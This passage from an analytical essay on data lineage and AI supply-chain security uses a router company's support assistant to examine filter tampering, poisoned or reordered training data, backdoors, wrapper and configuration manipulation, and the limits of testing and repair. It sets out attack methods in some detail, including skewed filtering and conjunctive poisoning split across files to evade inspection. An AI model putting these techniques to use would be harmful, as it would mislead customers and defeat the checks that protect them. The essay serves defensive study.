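An attacker can also cause harm without adding or altering any record. Suppose the cleaning job removes 5 per cent of the exported tickets for poor quality. Of the 400 tickets that warn customers to keep the firewall on, it should remove about 20. The attacker adjusts the filter so that it removes 380. Every remaining ticket is genuine, but the model now has only 20 examples of the warning to learn from.

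The total number of removed tickets would hardly change, because the filter removes about 55,000 anyway. An investigator who follows the lineage graph back from the model to the cleaned records wouldn't find the missing tickets, because nothing in the cleaned dataset derives from them. If the company has kept the original export, it can compare the two versions and count the removals by subject, which would make a removal rate of 95 per cent for firewall warnings easy to notice.

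That comparison can't reveal tickets that were never created. If a manager tells staff not to log calls about the firewall, the export will be incomplete but its hash will be correct. The company would need a separate record of the calls, such as the telephone system's count of calls on each subject.

Banerjee and Aarne write that an attacker can replace a good filter with a less accurate one, or corrupt a filter while someone is developing it. Rerunning the approved version would reveal the replacement but not the corruption, because the corrupted filter is the version that was approved.

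One suggested check on a filter is canary testing, which means planting known bad examples and checking that the filter removes them. Suppose a company plants 100. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of bad examples has only about a 10 per cent chance of missing any, while one that catches 90 per cent will almost certainly miss several. However, canaries about spam won't reveal that the filter has stopped catching bad advice about firewalls. The company must also remove any canaries that get through before it trains the model.

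Weighting can do similar harm, as with the altered sampling setting that draws 300 records 100 times as often as the others. The order of the records can matter too. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model and varied how they distributed the poisoned examples. When each poisoned batch contained more of these examples, the model needed to see more of them in total before it learned the backdoor. The distribution also affected how quickly the backdoor faded during later training on clean text, but the researchers had only three cases to compare and drew no conclusion about which arrangement makes a backdoor last longest.

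These experiments tested the order of poisoned examples, so they don't show how much damage someone could do by reordering harmless ones. Still, the company has little reason to let one person choose the order. It can derive the order from the data, as Choi and colleagues do, and have someone outside the training team choose the random number, so that the engineer can't privately try thousands of orders.

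### Prompts, templates and wrapper code

Some changes affect what customers read without touching the training data, the retrieval database or the model. The program around a language model, often called a wrapper, builds the prompt from a template, sends it to the model and formats the answer. It also reads settings from configuration files. Suppose the router company's wrapper ends every answer with a support number from a configuration file. An intruder who changes that file can send every customer to a number the intruder controls, while every document in the retrieval database still matches its hash.

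The answer log might not reveal this either. If it stores the model's answer before the wrapper adds the last line, the logged answer will be correct. The company therefore needs to log the text the customer received.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied a version of this attack that is harder to spot. They split the manipulation between a wrapper and a metadata file so that it took effect only when both were present. Someone who inspected only one of them could miss it. The researchers tested the attack on fifteen models, using harmless changes such as adding a visible notice to the answer.

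With no defence, the change appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of outputs from the five most recent models. The models' scores on standard tests usually changed little. For instance, accuracy at recognising whether a film review is positive went from 91.3 to 90.8 per cent. A company relying on these scores would probably not have noticed the manipulation.

The researchers then tried several defences, including programs that scan the wrapper or the metadata, but the change still appeared in 68 to 82 per cent of outputs. These figures probably overstate how much the defences helped. One defence signed the model but left the wrapper and metadata unsigned. That shouldn't affect an attack on the unsigned files, yet the rate still fell to between 75 and 82 per cent, so part of the drop may come from how the researchers processed and scored the outputs.

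Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack because any change to either file makes the signature invalid. Arif and colleagues also propose a program that compares the wrapper with a trusted version each time it runs and records the result. Both defences need a clean starting version, because a developer who planted the manipulation could sign the bundle and every later check would succeed.

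The router company can record the hashes, versions and authors of these files in the lineage of every answer, alongside those of the retrieved passages. It should also require a second person to approve changes to the files. A one-line change to a template can affect more customers than 300 changes to training records, and it takes effect without any training.

### Testing the finished system

Behavioural tests examine what the assistant does, so they can reveal harm whatever its source. They work well for problems that appear often. If the assistant gives the wrong support number in every answer, testers will find the error with a single question, provided they test the complete system rather than just the model.

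Backdoors are much harder to find. In Souly and colleagues' study, the poisoned fine-tuned models scored about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that tests based only on questions and answers are unlikely to find backdoors. Examining the model's internal calculations can often detect backdoors that such tests miss, but an attacker can design a backdoor to avoid this too.

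Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly and also used an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model to look for suspicious behaviour. These audits sometimes detected the hidden preference even though cleaning the data had failed to remove it. The audits were less successful when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Testers could make such tests more effective by using lineage records to choose what to ask. If an odd product code appears in 300 records from one contractor and almost nowhere else, testers can put that code into a few hundred ordinary questions and compare the answers. A program could list such phrases for every contractor and supplier. This method wouldn't work for the "inductive" backdoors that Banerjee and Aarne describe, in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour needs to appear in the training data.

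Because no test is certain to find a backdoor, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend restricting what a model that may be compromised can do. The router company could block any advice to switch off a customer's firewall and require a person to approve large refunds. The company can apply these rules without knowing who planted the backdoor or how, but they protect only against harms it has thought of.

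### Finding the source and repairing the damage

Supporters of lineage can reply that it is still useful even if it doesn't reveal the manipulation. Once someone discovers the harm, investigators can use the record to narrow the list of suspects and find what needs repair. In the contractor's case, the company would have to distrust only her work and the models trained on it, rather than all 1,048,576 training records.

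This is an advantage, but finding the account is easier than proving who was responsible. Zingg and colleagues point out that a user who finds a backdoor in an open model will have difficulty proving that the developer planted it, because someone else may have poisoned the data before the developer collected it. The contractor could similarly say that she copied her answers from a forum. A record of the page she copied would help test her story, but it wouldn't show whether she knew the text was harmful.

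How much lineage speeds up recovery depends on where the harm is. The company can restore a help document or a configuration file in minutes, but a model is harder to restore. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* states that nobody can check a model's weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. However, a company that has kept its older models can roll back to one of them. The router company can put January's model, which predates the contractor's work, back into service while it trains a new one without her records.

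According to Zingg and colleagues, quicker repairs, such as making a model forget particular data or giving it more safety training, don't reliably remove a vulnerability, so a robust repair would probably require retraining. The router company can afford to repeat its fine-tuning. But if the poison is in the base model, every version fine-tuned from it, including January's, may have inherited the backdoor. The company would then have to switch to another base model or wait for the developer to retrain this one. In the meantime, it could use its own lineage record only to identify which products to withdraw.
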